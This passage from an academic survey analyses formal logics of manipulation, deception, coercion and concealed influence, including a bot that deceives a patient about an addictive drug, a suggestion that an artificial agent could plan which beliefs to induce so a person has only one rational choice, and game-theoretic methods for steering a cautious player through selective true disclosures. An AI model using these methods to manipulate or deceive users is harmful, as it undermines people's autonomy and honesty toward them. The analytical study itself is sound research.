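The alternatives are harder to deal with. If the optimist thinks that even one of them might turn out well, choosing that one is also rational. This may be why the seller on the shopping website adds that there is no better product anywhere, although the theorem requires the buyer to hold the stronger belief that nothing else would turn out well.

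Bonnet and colleagues also outline a version for pessimists, in which i persuades j that a has no bad consequences and that every other option does. An insurance company that dwells on what could happen to people without a policy is trying to produce the second belief.

An artificial agent could use the theorem in reverse, starting from the action it wants the target to take and working out which beliefs would make that action the target's only rational choice. *A Simple Framework for Cognitive Planning* (Fernandez Davila, Longin and colleagues, 2021) studies planning of this general kind, in which an artificial agent uses dialogue to try to change a person's beliefs and intentions so that the person behaves in a certain way.

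### The bot, John and Ann

The formal version of the medical example starts when John already has the drug, and concerns whether he takes it. Bonnet and colleagues use nine premises:

- (1, 2) The bot knows John believes that, if the bot suggests the drug, taking it is the one way to end his pain and will not make him addicted.
- (3) The bot and Ann know John believes that his future is good exactly if he is free of both pain and addiction.
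- (4) The bot knows that it is making the suggestion and that John is aware of this.
- (5) The bot knows that John has the drug, that Ann is not hiding it yet, and that John can decline to take it.
- (6) At the next moment, Ann knowingly hides the drug.
- (7) Ann knows that John will still have the drug at that moment and will be able to take it.
- (8) The bot knows that John will be optimistically rational.
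- (9) The bot knows that taking the drug leads to addiction, and that John's future is bad exactly if he is addicted.

After the bot's suggestion, John believes that taking the drug will be good for him. He also believes that not taking it will not be good, because he would still be in pain. Since he is an optimist, his only rational choice is to take it. Bonnet and colleagues conclude from the first eight premises that the bot influences John to ingest the drug, and that one moment later Ann influences him not to ingest any more. Adding the ninth premise, they conclude that the bot malevolently deceives John about the addiction.

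Some of the premises need the same kind of repair as the theorem. Premises 4 and 6 use *ex ante* knowledge. If the bot knew *ex ante* that it would make the suggestion, it would have no other choice, so it could not do anything deliberately. The same is true of Ann when she hides the pills. The premises should instead say that the bot and Ann know what they are doing given their own choices. John also cannot know about the suggestion while the bot is still choosing whether to make it. He learns of it a moment later without an extra premise, because in EVAL everyone does.

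The ninth premise fits poorly with the scale of good, neutral and bad. If the drug ends John's pain but makes him addicted, he gets what he likes and fails to avoid what he dislikes, so his future should be neutral, but the premise stipulates that it is bad. A scale with three values cannot express that addiction is much worse than back pain.

The conclusion depends mostly on the first two premises, under which John already believes, before the bot has said anything, that if it recommends the drug, the drug is safe and effective. EVAL can show what follows from John's trust in the bot, but it can't explain why he trusts it.

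### Taking away the alternatives

Bonnet and colleagues call Ann's method regimentation, which means influencing people by changing their options instead of their beliefs. They reason that once Ann has hidden the pills, John can only do nothing. An agent's only option is automatically rational. And because it is now settled that John will not take the drug, he also "sees to it" in Chellas's sense that he does not. Ann therefore influences him. (Strictly, the rules about effects imply only that reaching for absent pills would achieve nothing. That John cannot even reach for them is an additional assumption.)

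Under Lorini and Sartor's 2014 definition, this is not influence, because the target must still be able to do otherwise, as agent 2 can in the fruit example. Herzig and colleagues kept this requirement in 2022. In one of their examples, which resembles Ann's method, Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot swim to the sirens. In their logic, he deliberately sees to it that he will later see to it that he stays away, but the later "sees to it" is only Chellas's operator, which does not require that he could do otherwise.

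The 2014 requirement seems better for a theory of manipulation. We would normally say that Ann stopped John from taking the drug, not that she got him to refuse it. Without the requirement, influence also covers far too much. Suppose Ann knowingly turns on the kitchen light. A moment later it is settled that the light is on, so John counts as "seeing to it" that the light is on, and Ann counts as having influenced him to do so.

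This is easy to repair, since Bonnet and colleagues mention that one can define their rational operators with deliberative STIT instead. Replacing [j stit]p with [j dstit]p in the definition of influence would exclude both the light and the hidden pills. The bot would still influence John, but only if we drop premise 8, which leaves him no alternative to taking the drug.

Manipulators can also lie about what options people have. A shop might falsely claim that an item is the last one in stock, so that customers think they will not be able to buy it tomorrow. EVAL cannot represent this directly, because it assumes that agents know which actions they will be able to choose after any sequence of joint actions. A modeller would have to say that customers can place an order tomorrow regardless of stock, and that the shop deceives them about whether the order would succeed.

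### Truthful and open influence

Bonnet and colleagues say that they do not explicitly model deceiving someone by telling the truth, and that it falls under persuasion. This is right for a seller who discloses selected facts without causing any false belief. But the definition of deception depends on the resulting belief, whatever words produced it, so a successful half-truth counts as deception. For example, a seller who remarks that a faulty product passed inspection may knowingly persuade the buyer that there is no fault while believing that there is one.

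Selective disclosure without false beliefs is also hard to describe as influence in EVAL. In Franke and van Rooij's example, the seller truthfully rules out two of the product's six possible conditions, which raises its average value above that of the alternative, and the customer buys it. If "good" means better than the alternative and "bad" means worse, the product's best outcome is good and its worst is bad both before and after the disclosure. An optimist would have bought the product anyway and a pessimist still declines, so the seller influences neither. This example would require degrees of belief, which Bonnet and colleagues hope to add to the logic.

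None of the definitions requires concealment. The armed robber and the friend who openly asks for help both satisfy the definition of influence, as long as complying is the target's only rational choice and would not have been without the threat or request. *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems*, by contrast, makes concealment part of the definition of manipulation. One might try to add concealment to EVAL with the clause "j does not know that i is influencing j".

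This clause would have no effect, because j never knows about the influence at the moment it happens, even if i is threatening j with a gun. Influence is deliberate, so i must have had an alternative. By the independence of agents, whatever j chooses is compatible with that alternative, so j cannot rule it out while i is still choosing. Requiring i to deliberately ensure j's ignorance would instead exclude every case, because nobody can deliberately ensure something that is true in every model.

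A clause about belief would exclude only some cases, because John can believe that the bot is trying to influence him without knowing that it is. But after the bot makes the suggestion, John must know that it did. The bot can hide what it knew about the drug and about John, but not the suggestion itself. Viewers of the subliminal advertisement never learn that the words appeared on the screen, and EVAL cannot represent this.

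## Hidden influence: the KBE logic of Leturc and Bonnet

To study concealment, a logic needs some models in which the target knows about the influence and others in which the target does not. EVAL has no models of the first kind, because nobody in it knows about an influence while it is happening. KBE, which Leturc and Bonnet published a year before EVAL and extended in 2022, has both. It is a simpler logic, without the histories and named actions that Bonnet and colleagues use, and it has four operators for each agent:

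- K_i φ means that i knows φ;
- B_i φ means that i believes φ;
- E_i φ means that i's actions lead to φ, whether or not i meant them to;
- Ed_i φ means that φ is a deliberate effect of i's, which i decided on and anticipated.

In KBE, E_i covers all the consequences of an act, as a STIT operator does, whereas the same symbol in BIAT logics need not cover them. The BIAT-like operator in KBE is Ed_i.

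### Effects and side effects

E_i has an ordinary relation between worlds, where E_i(w) is the set of worlds that i's actions in w leave open. E_i φ is true at w if φ is true at all of those worlds. The relation divides the worlds into separate groups, much as choices divide histories in STIT. But KBE does not assume that agents are independent, so one agent's actions can rule out what another might otherwise have done. As a result, a formula such as E_i E_j φ can be true even if φ is false at some worlds.

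Ed_i has neighbourhood semantics. At each world w, agent i has a list of sets of worlds, written Ed_i(w), and Ed_i φ is true at w if the set of worlds where φ is true is on that list.

The staged car crash shows why KBE needs both operators. Three worlds are enough.

| World | Does the car crash? | Does someone on the road die? |
|---|---|---|
| w | yes | yes |
| x | yes | no |
| y | no | no |

The actual world is w, and the driver's actions leave only w open, so E_i is true of both the crash and the death. Deliberative STIT would treat both as deliberate, since neither happens in y and so neither was inevitable. In KBE, we can make {w, x}, the set of worlds where the car crashes, the only set on the driver's list at w. The crash is then a deliberate effect, but the death is not, because it happens only in w and {w} is not on the list. This holds even if the driver knew that someone would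 die.

A logic of manipulation has to exclude side effects, such as a purchase emptying the buyer's bank account. Excluding them matters even more for concealment, because people often fail to notice what influences them even though nobody is hiding it. For example, a friend in a good mood may talk someone into an evening out without either of them thinking about why it worked. If concealment covered every effect of an agent's actions, the friend would be concealing the influence. With Ed_i, the friend conceals it only by deliberately keeping the other person unaware of it.

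The operator can make this distinction only if the model includes x, a world where the crash is harmless, however unlikely that was on that road. If we delete x, the crash and the death happen in exactly the same world, so the driver deliberately brings about both or neither.

### Axioms for deliberate effects

Leturc and Bonnet give Ed_i five axioms. The symbol ⊤ stands for any tautology.

| Axiom | Reason |
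|---|---|
| ¬Ed_i ⊤ | Nobody deliberately brings about what is true in any case. |
| Ed_i φ → E_i φ | A deliberate effect is an effect. |
| Ed_i φ ∧ Ed_i ψ → Ed_i(φ ∧ ψ) | An agent with two deliberate effects also brings about their combination deliberately. |
| Ed_i φ → K_i Ed_i φ | Agents know what they are deliberately doing. |
| ¬Ed_i φ → K_i ¬Ed_i φ | Agents know what they are not deliberately doing. |

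The converse of the third axiom does not hold. For example, someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake does not deliberately eat the dough and, separately, deliberately eat the hazelnuts. Not everyone will share this intuition, but the converse would also conflict with the first axiom, because φ is equivalent to φ ∧ ⊤ and so Ed_i φ would imply Ed_i ⊤.

The first three axioms are close to the usual ones for BIAT, but the two about knowledge go further than Elgesem's theory of action, in which agents need not be aware of their goals. Troquard, in *Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of “bringing-it-about”*, reports Elgesem's example of Bob Beamon's long jump of 8.90 metres at the 1968 Olympics. Beamon brought about a jump of that length, but he probably wasn't aiming for exactly 8.90 metres. In KBE the length would be an effect of his actions but not a deliberate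 one.

These axioms also limit what KBE can describe. If Ed_i φ is true, i knows that it is true. Agent i also knows that Ed_i φ implies φ, because this is a theorem. So Ed_i φ implies K_i φ, which means that agents succeed at whatever they deliberately do and know that they have succeeded. In KBE, an advertiser who shows a commercial to a million people without knowing which of them will buy does not deliberately make any particular viewer buy, even if the commercial works on thousands of them.

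KBE drops negative introspection because, according to *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems*, humans do not always know what they do not know. The last axiom is hard to reconcile with this reason, since it implies that humans always know what they are not deliberately doing. For example, Manne's Joan would have to know that she is not trying to make her relatives feel guilty.

### Eight forms of manipulation

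Leturc and Bonnet's working definition of manipulation combines deliberate use of the target with concealment. They distinguish making the target act from preventing it from acting. Either kind is soft if it concerns anything the target's actions lead to, and strong if it concerns only what the target does deliberately.

| Form | What the manipulator brings about | What the manipulator hides |
|---|---|---|
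| Soft, making the target act | E_j φ | Ed_i E_j φ |
| Strong, making the target act | Ed_j φ | Ed_i Ed_j φ |
| Soft, preventing an act | ¬E_j φ | Ed_i ¬E_j φ |
| Strong, preventing an act | ¬Ed_j φ | Ed_i ¬Ed_j φ |

Each row has two versions, depending on whether the target does not know the formula in the last column or does not believe it, which makes eight forms. For example, a seller who softly manipulates a buyer into a purchase q, and hides this from the buyer's knowledge, satisfies

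Ed_i(E_j q ∧ ¬K_j Ed_i E_j q)

In words, the seller deliberately brings it about that the buyer's actions lead to the purchase and that the buyer does not know that the seller deliberately brought this about.

The names "soft" and "strong" suit the first two rows better than the others. Deliberately doing something implies doing it, so making someone deliberately buy achieves more than making them buy. With prevention the implication is reversed, so strong prevention achieves less than soft prevention. A website that stops customers from comparing prices at all also stops them from deliberately comparing prices, but a website that stops only deliberate comparison may still let a customer find a cheaper offer by accident.

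An eclipse attack is an example of prevention. In a peer-to-peer network, computers (called nodes) exchange messages directly with one another. The attacker cuts off the messages to and from one node, which drops out of the network without believing that it is under attack. If φ is any communication by the node, the formula is

Ed_i(¬E_j φ ∧ ¬B_j Ed_i ¬E_j φ)

In this example nobody lies or appeals to the target's wishes, and the target is a machine. The formula fits the example well, but it also fits a burglar who secretly cuts a householder's telephone line, because the householder cannot call the police and does not believe that anyone has arranged this. Most people would call that sabotage rather than manipulation. Manipulation ordinarily works through the target's decisions, but the formulas for prevention do not require the target to decide anything. Lorini and Sartor's operator would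 exclude both cases because it requires that the target be able to do otherwise.

### Hiding from knowledge and hiding from belief

In KBE, agents believe whatever they know, so a target who does not believe that the seller is behind the purchase does not know it either. However, the target can believe it without knowing it. Preventing the target from believing something is therefore a stronger form of concealment, and harder to achieve, than preventing the target from knowing it.

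A form with the stronger concealment does not necessarily imply the matching form with the weaker one. If the seller deliberately prevents the buyer from believing something, the seller's actions also ensure that the buyer does not know it. The buyer's lack of knowledge is then an effect in the sense of E_i, but it need not be a deliberate one, because Ed_i does not carry over to consequences. The seller's list can include the set of worlds where the buyer does not believe something without including the larger set where the buyer does not know it.

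The general definition avoids the problem by joining all eight forms with "or", so i manipulates j if any of them holds. The weaker concealment is therefore always enough.

### Plans with more than two parts

The hazelnut cake example shows a problem with these formulas. Suppose the seller deliberately brings about a combined effect in which the buyer buys, does not know why, and pays with the shop's own credit card. Deliberately bringing about a combined effect does not imply deliberately bringing about part of it, so the formula for soft manipulation, which mentions only the purchase and the ignorance, does not follow. The seller would then not meet the definition, only because the plan was more detailed.

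Leturc and Bonnet therefore let the formula include one more conjunct. They fix a finite set Σ of formulas, which represents what the agents can reason about. Σ contains ⊤ and its negation, all the parts of its formulas, and the negation of every formula that is not itself a negation. The full definition of soft manipulation with concealment from knowledge is

⋁_{ψ ∈ Σ} Ed_i(E_j φ ∧ ¬K_j Ed_i E_j φ ∧ ψ)

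The large "or" means the formula holds for at least one ψ in Σ. Taking ψ to be ⊤ gives the simple version, and taking it to be "the buyer pays with the shop's card" covers the detailed plan. If ψ contradicts the other conjuncts, that disjunct is false, since nobody can deliberately bring about a contradiction. Σ must be finite because a formula cannot be infinitely long.

KBE treats all the other forms the same way, so it defines manipulation only relative to Σ. If the seller manipulates the buyer relative to one set of formulas, the seller also does so relative to any larger set. A negative answer is less secure. An auditor who finds no manipulation has ruled out only what the formulas in Σ can describe, and the seller's plan might include something that nobody put into Σ.

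### Coercion, persuasion and deception

KBE's formula for coercion turns concealment into its opposite:

⋁_{ψ ∈ Σ} Ed_i(Ed_j φ ∧ K_j Ed_i Ed_j φ ∧ ψ)

The coercer deliberately makes the target act deliberately, and also deliberately makes the target know this, as the armed robber does.

Leturc and Bonnet express persuasion as Ed_i(B_j φ ∧ ψ) for some ψ in Σ, which means that i deliberately brings it about that j believes φ. They give two formulas for deception, also with some ψ in Σ.

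- In *source concealment*, i persuades j of φ and hides having done so: Ed_i(B_j φ ∧ ¬K_j Ed_i B_j φ ∧ ψ). People who spread rumours on the stock market to make others buy or sell are an example.
- In a *credible lie*, i believes that φ is false, persuades j of φ, and hides this disbelief: B_i ¬φ ∧ Ed_i(B_j φ ∧ ¬K_j B_i ¬φ ∧ ψ).

Source concealment does not require φ to be false, or i to believe that it is, so it would count someone who anonymously sends a journalist accurate documents as a deceiver. The formula for a credible lie is closer to the usual meaning of deception. It has no operator for communication, so it covers planting false evidence as well as telling lies. Unlike the definitions of Sakama and colleagues, it requires the lie to succeed.

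A related theorem is that Ed_i B_j φ implies E_i ¬B_j K_k ¬φ, for any agent k. If the seller persuades the buyer that a product is sound, the seller's actions also ensure that the buyer does not believe any reviewer knows the product to be unsound. Otherwise the buyer would have to conclude that it is unsound, and would hold contradictory beliefs. Agent k may also be the seller, so the buyer does not believe that the seller knows of a fault. The last clause of the credible lie is still needed, because the buyer could know that the seller *believes* there is a fault and think the seller mistaken.

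### Acting through another

In KBE, a version of the maxim that whoever acts through another acts in person is a theorem:

(Ed_i E_j φ ∨ Ed_i Ed_j φ) → E_i φ

The proof starts from the principle that whatever an agent deliberately brings about is an effect of its actions. If i deliberately brings it about that j's actions lead to φ, then i's actions lead to j's actions leading to φ. Whatever j's actions lead to is true, and E_i covers everything that follows from what i does, so i's actions lead to φ. The same reasoning applies if j acts deliberately. The proof also works for the longer formulas that include concealment and a further conjunct ψ.

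In BIAT logics, one has to adopt or reject this principle as a separate axiom. Elgesem rejects it, arguing (as quoted by Troquard) that people are normally not the agents of a consequence if another agent "interferes in the causal chain". In KBE, the principle follows without an extra axiom because its conclusion uses E_i, which covers all consequences.

Leturc and Bonnet take the theorem to mean that a manipulator bears some responsibility for the target's illegal acts. But E_i φ also describes the driver's relation to the death on the road, so the theorem does not show that the manipulator deliberately brought about what the target did. If a seller deliberately gets a buyer to buy, Ed_i E_j q is true, but Ed_i q can be false.

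### The seller and the buyer

Leturc and Bonnet apply KBE to the sale on the shopping website. Let p be "the buyer trusts the seller on quality" and q be "the buyer buys". Their model has four worlds:

- in w, the seller builds trust in order to get the buyer to buy;
- in v, the buyer trusts the seller and buys, but the seller did not deliberately bring about the purchase;
- in u, the buyer buys without trusting the seller, and knows that the seller intended the purchase;
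- in a, the buyer neither trusts the seller nor buys.

The seller can tell all four worlds apart, but the buyer cannot tell w from v. Each believes exactly what they know. In each of w, v and u, the buyer's actions leave all three of those worlds open, and the buyer's one deliberate effect is {w, v, u}, the set of worlds with a purchase. In a, the buyer's actions leave only a open. The seller's lists of deliberate effects are longer.

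| World | The seller's deliberate effects |
|---|---|
| w | {w, v}, {w, v, u}, {w, u, a}, {w, v, a}, {w}, {w, a}, {w, u} |
| v | {v}, {w, v} |
| u | {u}, {w, v, u} |
| a | {w, a} |

The first four sets in the top row are the seller's plans. {w, v} is the set of worlds where the buyer trusts the seller, and {w, v, u} is the set where the buyer buys. {w, u, a} is the set where "if the seller deliberately builds trust, the seller deliberately gets the buyer to buy" is true. The fourth, {w, v, a}, concerns concealment. The other three sets are included because the list must contain the overlap of any two of its sets.

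We can now check that the seller manipulates the buyer in w.

1. E_j q is true at w, v and u, because the buyer's actions lead to the purchase there.
2. The set {w, v, u} is on the seller's lists at w and u, so Ed_i E_j q is true at those two worlds and no others.
3. In w, the buyer cannot rule out v, where Ed_i E_j q is false. So the buyer does not know it in w, and does not know it in v or a either. Only in u does the buyer know it. "The buyer does not know that the seller deliberately got the buyer to buy" is therefore true at {w, v, a}.
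4. This set is on the seller's list at w, so the buyer's ignorance there is a deliberate effect.
5. The purchase and the ignorance are both true exactly at {w, v}, which is also on the list at w. So Ed_i(E_j q ∧ ¬K_j Ed_i E_j q) is true at w, and with ψ as ⊤ this is soft manipulation with concealment from knowledge.

The strong form and both forms of concealment from belief are also true at w, because the buyer purchases deliberately at every world where there is a purchase, and belief coincides with knowledge.

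The seller coerces the buyer in u. Ed_j q is true at w, v and u, so Ed_i Ed_j q is true at w and u, and the buyer knows this only in u. So u is the only world where Ed_j q and K_j Ed_i Ed_j q are both true. The set {u} is on the seller's list at u, so the coercion formula Ed_i(Ed_j q ∧ K_j Ed_i Ed_j q) is true there. The seller does not manipulate the buyer in u, because the buyer knows that Ed_i Ed_j q is true.

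#### What else the model implies

The formula for manipulation is also true at v, although v is described as the world where the seller does not deliberately get the buyer to buy. In v the seller deliberately wins the buyer's trust, so the set {w, v} is on the seller's list there. But the buyer trusts the seller in exactly the worlds where the buyer buys without knowing of any influence. Ed_i therefore holds for both the trust and the unknowing purchase or for neither, so the seller counts as a manipulator for having deliberately won the buyer's trust.

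This resembles the crash model without its harmless crash. Leturc and Bonnet left out worlds where the buyer trusts the seller but does not buy, to keep the example readable. With such a world, the set of worlds where the buyer trusts the seller would differ from the set with an unnoticed purchase, and the seller's list at v could contain the trust set without the purchase set.

The buyer's knowledge in w is also odd. "The seller deliberately wins the buyer's trust" is true at w and v, the two worlds that the buyer considers possible, so the buyer knows it. The buyer just doesn't know whether the seller also brought about the purchase. Real customers are more likely to be in nearly the opposite position, knowing that the website is trying to sell them something but not that "you are free to check" is a technique for winning their trust. KBE has no names for actions, so it cannot directly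 express that a target knows the aim but not the method.

Finally, the seller's actions settle every fact in this model. A deliberate effect must hold in every world that the agent's actions leave open, and {w} is on the seller's list at each world w, so the seller's actions at w can leave only w open. E_i φ is therefore true whenever φ is true. If the model included the weather, the seller's actions would bring that about too. The theorem about acting through another adds nothing in such a model, because its conclusion already holds for every fact.

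It also means that once the seller has acted as in w, the buyer cannot decline. In STIT, independence would require another world where the seller does the same thing and the buyer declines. KBE has no such requirement, so it can treat the purchase as both the seller's doing and the buyer's deliberate act. It does not explain how the seller's words could make it impossible for the buyer to decline.

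### A robber who manipulates

Adding worlds to a small model does not always prevent mistakes like the one about v. An armed robbery can be modelled with three worlds, where φ is "the robber gets the wallet". In w the passer-by deliberately hands it over at gunpoint. In x the passer-by panics and drops it, bringing about φ but not deliberately. In y the passer-by keeps it. Both people can tell all three worlds apart. In w, the robber's only deliberate effect is {w}, namely that the passer-by deliberately hands over the wallet.

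The robber coerces the passer-by in w, as expected, but also manipulates the passer-by. E_j φ is true at w and x, and {w, x} is not on the robber's list, so Ed_i E_j φ is false in every world. The passer-by cannot know something false, so ¬K_j Ed_i E_j φ is true in every world. If the extra conjunct ψ is Ed_j φ, the three conjuncts in the definition of soft manipulation are true together only at w, and {w} is on the robber's list.

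The problem comes from the extra conjunct, which was meant to cover manipulators whose use of the target is part of a larger plan and not a deliberate effect by itself. In exactly those cases Ed_i E_j φ is false, so the target cannot know it, and someone who announces the whole plan still satisfies the concealment clause.

One repair is to require the manipulator to hide the plan that the manipulator actually has. For some ψ in Σ, the following should be true:

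Ed_i(E_j φ ∧ ψ) ∧ Ed_i ¬K_j Ed_i(E_j φ ∧ ψ)

The seller in w still satisfies the revised condition, with ψ as ⊤. The robber does not, because the passer-by knows the robber's only plan. The seller in v also fails it, because the buyer knows that the seller is deliberately winning trust. Because the revised condition requires the hiding to be a separate deliberate effect, it misses a manipulator for whom using the target and hiding that use form one indivisible aim.

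### Open influence without pressure

The coercion formula is too broad for a different reason. Leturc and Bonnet describe coercion in words as influence "by means of pressure", but the formula does not mention pressure. When a friend openly asks for help with moving house and gets it, the friend deliberately brings it about that the other person deliberately helps, and that the other person knows this. The formula is true, so by this definition the friend has coerced the helper. The same problem arises in world u of the shopping model, where nobody threatens the buyer, who sees what the seller is after and buys anyway.

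In the KBE logic, the mother who openly makes her daughter feel guilty also counts as coercing her rather than manipulating her, because the daughter knows what her mother is doing. Bělohrad treats open manipulation the same way, and Cohen's objection about doctors and drug representatives applies here too.

Definitions of manipulation outside logic can include pressure directly. A broad definition in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), for example, covers a human who is under pressure because the agent will penalise them for not doing what it says. KBE cannot express this because it has no preferences and no operator for what would have happened, so it cannot compare what happens to the target after complying with what would have happened after refusing. A modeller could add a basic proposition for "i has attached a penalty to refusal" to the coercion formula, which would separate the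 robber from the friend. To settle whether the mother coerces her daughter, the modeller would still have to decide by hand whether guilt counts as a penalty.

### Suspicion, time and awareness

A target who strongly suspects the truth can still count as manipulated. Suppose we change the shopping model so that in w and v the buyer finds only w plausible, but still cannot rule out v. The buyer now believes that the seller is behind the purchase, so concealment from belief fails in w. Concealment from knowledge still succeeds, because the buyer's knowledge has not changed. The general definition requires only one of the two, so it still classes the buyer as manipulated.

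This seems right for some cases. A mother may speak so carefully that her daughter is convinced she is being made to feel guilty but can never quite be sure. If the mother deliberately leaves room for denial, KBE counts her as a manipulator after all, and only a fully open guilt trip does not count as manipulation. But the result is awkward for anyone who makes concealment a condition of manipulation for Goodin's reason, that telling people they are being manipulated tells them something new, because the suspicious buyer would learn little from being told.

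KBE has no operators for time, so it also cannot express how long the concealment lasts or that the seller won the buyer's trust before using it. The trust, the purchase and the buyer's ignorance all belong to a single world, so the same formula holds whether the buyer sees through the trick a minute after paying or never does.

The most important simplification is that Leturc and Bonnet use the target's lack of knowledge in place of unawareness, which they leave to later work. Someone can fail to know that a seller is steering them because they have considered the idea and cannot tell whether it is true, or because it has never occurred to them. Logicians represent the difference with an awareness function, which lists the formulas each agent has in mind at each world. Leturc and Bonnet instead assume that every agent is aware of every formula in Σ, which in the shopping model includes "the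 seller deliberately gets the buyer to buy". The buyer in w has therefore thought of this possibility, cannot rule it out, and might go and check. Viewers of a subliminal advertisement would have no reason to check, because the possibility would not have occurred to them.

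## Manipulation by true information in games

A seller who reveals only some of the facts can sell a bad product without causing any false belief, but neither KBE nor EVAL can explain why the customer buys it. A game describes what each player can do, what each outcome is worth to each player, and what the players know when they choose. A manipulator can therefore change what players choose by changing only what they know.

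### An outsider who controls what the players know

Rohit Parikh, Çağıl Taşdemir and Andreas Witzel studied manipulation by true information in *The Power of Knowledge in Games* (2013). Their "knowledge manipulator" makes no moves, but decides what the players find out and receives a payoff when the game ends. Artemov and Prud'homme note in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) that one could treat this manipulator as an extra player, but that Parikh and colleagues prefer to keep it outside the game.

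In the first example, a wife chooses between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert, and then her husband chooses. The first number in each cell is her payoff and the second is his.

| | Husband chooses Bach | Husband chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Wife chooses Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Wife chooses Stravinsky | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

The wife knows her husband's payoffs and temperament, but he does not know hers. If he will see her choice, he will match it, so she chooses Bach, and she gets 3 and he gets 2. Now suppose the manipulator hides her choice from him, and she knows this. If he is aggressive (Parikh and colleagues' word for what EVAL calls an optimist), he chooses Stravinsky, which could bring him 3. She foresees this and chooses Stravinsky too, so she gets 2 and he gets 3. A manipulator who wants them both at the Stravinsky concert should therefore hide her choice from him, which also leaves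 him better off.

The wife achieves nothing by hiding her choice if her husband is cautious, the equivalent of EVAL's pessimist. He chooses Bach because its worst payoff is 1, compared with 0 for Stravinsky, and she chooses Bach too.

The manipulator cannot always predict the result. Parikh and colleagues describe another game in which a cautious second player does not see the first player's move. Each player gets 3 if the second player starts by considering his own worst outcomes, and 4 if he starts by working out what the first player will do. The outcome is unique if the first player knows the second's payoffs but the second does not know the first's, because then only the first player can work out what the other will do.

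A manipulator who shares information has to decide how much to share. Gerbrandy (2007), in *Communication strategies in games*, combined dynamic epistemic logic with game theory to study what acts of communication are worth to the players. According to Artemov and Prud'homme, he showed that partial disclosure can be strictly better than full disclosure. Well-meaning informants face a similar choice. Eliaz and Serrano (2010) consider cases where agents act on the information they receive in ways that leave everyone worse off, and ask whether it would be better to give them less precise information.

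### One promise to a cautious player

Artemov and Prud'homme make the manipulator a player in the game. Two players, the target A and the manipulator B, take turns, and A moves first. A does not reliably know whether B is rational, so A compares moves by their guaranteed payoff, the lowest payoff that could still follow. This is the maximin rule, which the cautious husband also follows. B knows that A reasons this way. Before play starts, B can disclose what it will do at particular points in the game, and must then do it. Each disclosure removes a branch from the tree of possible continuations. No two outcomes are worth the same to a player, so A never has to break a tie.

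In the first example, A and B each move once. A could be, for instance, a customer who either subscribes or makes a single purchase, and B a shop that then provides good or poor service.

| A's move | B's reply | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| subscribe | poor service | 0 | less than 3 |
| subscribe | good service | 2 | 3 |
| buy once | poor service | 1 | less than 2 |
| buy once | good service | 3 | 2 |

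If the shop discloses nothing, subscribing guarantees the customer a payoff of 0 and buying once guarantees 1, so the customer buys once. The shop then provides good service because that suits it better, and the customer gets 3 and the shop gets 2.

Now the shop truthfully announces that subscribers will get good service. This removes the outcome worth 0, so subscribing guarantees 2, and the customer subscribes. The customer's guaranteed payoff has risen from 1 to 2, but the payoff the customer actually receives has fallen from 3 to 2, while the shop's has risen from 2 to 3.

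The customer believes nothing false and has applied the maximin rule correctly both times. The shop left out that people who buy once would also get good service. If it had announced this too, the customer would have compared a guaranteed payoff of 2 with a guaranteed payoff of 3 and bought once. Partial disclosure therefore serves the shop better here than full disclosure.

A true disclosure removes some of B's possible replies, which can raise the worst outcome of a branch but never lower it. A therefore always receives at least the payoff that A could have guaranteed if B had kept silent, which is 1 in this example. Franke and van Rooij's customer, who calculates averages, has no such guarantee.

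### Why n disclosures are enough

In longer games, A also has to anticipate A's own later choices, so Artemov and Prud'homme work backwards from the end. At A's last decision, A compares the guaranteed payoffs of the two moves as before. At an earlier decision, each move is worth the lowest payoff that could still follow, assuming A keeps choosing cautiously.

They consider binary games of depth 2n, where every decision is between two moves and each player makes n decisions on the way to any outcome. They then define two notions:

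- A path through the tree is *possible* if, once B has revealed its moves along the path, staying on the path guarantees A strictly more than leaving it, at every point on the path where A moves.
- An outcome is *inducible* if some possible path ends there.

Their theorem is that B can bring about any possible path with at most n true disclosures. The proof takes four steps.

1. B reveals its moves along the path. This removes from A's consideration only the outcomes that are inconsistent with those moves.
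2. Because the path is possible, staying on it now guarantees A more than leaving it, wherever A has to move. So A stays on it.
3. B stays on it too, because B must do what it has disclosed.
4. The path contains n of B's decisions, so B needs at most n disclosures.

The proof is short because the definition of a possible path already contains most of the conclusion, but the definition leads to a simple test. A path is possible exactly when A's payoff at the end is higher than the guaranteed payoff of every branch that A turns down on the way. The argument works backward from A's last decision on the path. A knows B's final move, so staying on the path guarantees A the payoff at the end. If that is more than the other branch guarantees, A can count on the same payoff one decision earlier, and the argument repeats up to the start. B's disclosures concern only moves on the path, so they do not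 affect the branches that A turns down.

In one of Artemov and Prud'homme's examples, n is 2 and the 16 outcomes are worth 0 to 15 to A, in order from left to right. Without disclosures, the left half of the tree guarantees A an outcome worth 2, and the right half guarantees one worth 10.

- The outcome worth 15 is inducible. On the way there, A turns down the left half, which guarantees 2, and later a branch that guarantees 12.
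- The outcome worth 12 is not inducible, because A would have to turn down a branch that guarantees 14.
- None of the outcomes worth 0 to 7 is inducible, because A would have to turn down the right half and its guaranteed 10. No disclosure can get A to go left.

Only the outcomes worth 10, 11, 14 and 15 pass the test, and B can choose whichever of them it likes best.

With n = 10, the tree has 1,048,576 outcomes and 699,050 points at which B might have to move, yet B can bring about any inducible outcome with only ten disclosures. Disclosures about branches that B wants A to avoid would not help, since they can only raise what those branches guarantee A.

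B still has to find the best path. Artemov and Prud'homme leave efficient methods for this to future work, because the number of candidate paths grows exponentially with n. If the whole tree is available, the test makes the search straightforward. One pass from the bottom up computes what every branch guarantees, and one pass from the top down compares each outcome with the branches that A would turn down to reach it. A computer could easily do this for a million outcomes. The practical difficulties arise when the game is too long to write out or B does not know the target's payoffs.

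### Promises, threats and suspicion

The shop's promise fails if the customer's two payoffs for subscribing are swapped. The reply the shop prefers is then worth 0 to the customer, and the other reply is worth 2. If the shop discloses the reply it prefers, the customer learns that subscribing would yield 0 and still buys once. Artemov and Prud'homme conclude that neither outcome after subscribing is inducible.

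That is right if B can disclose only what it would do anyway. Their formal definition, though, lets B commit to any move. The shop could commit to the reply worth 2 to the customer, who would then subscribe. The shop would gain from this only if that reply were worth more to it than the 2 it gets by keeping silent.

If B can make any commitment, it can also make threats. In the original example, the shop could commit to giving poor service to anyone who buys once. How well promises and threats work depends on how A makes decisions. The table compares a cautious customer, an aggressive one, and one who only avoids dominated moves (those that are worse than some alternative no matter what B does).

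| What the shop discloses | Cautious | Aggressive | Avoids dominated moves |
|---|---|---|---|
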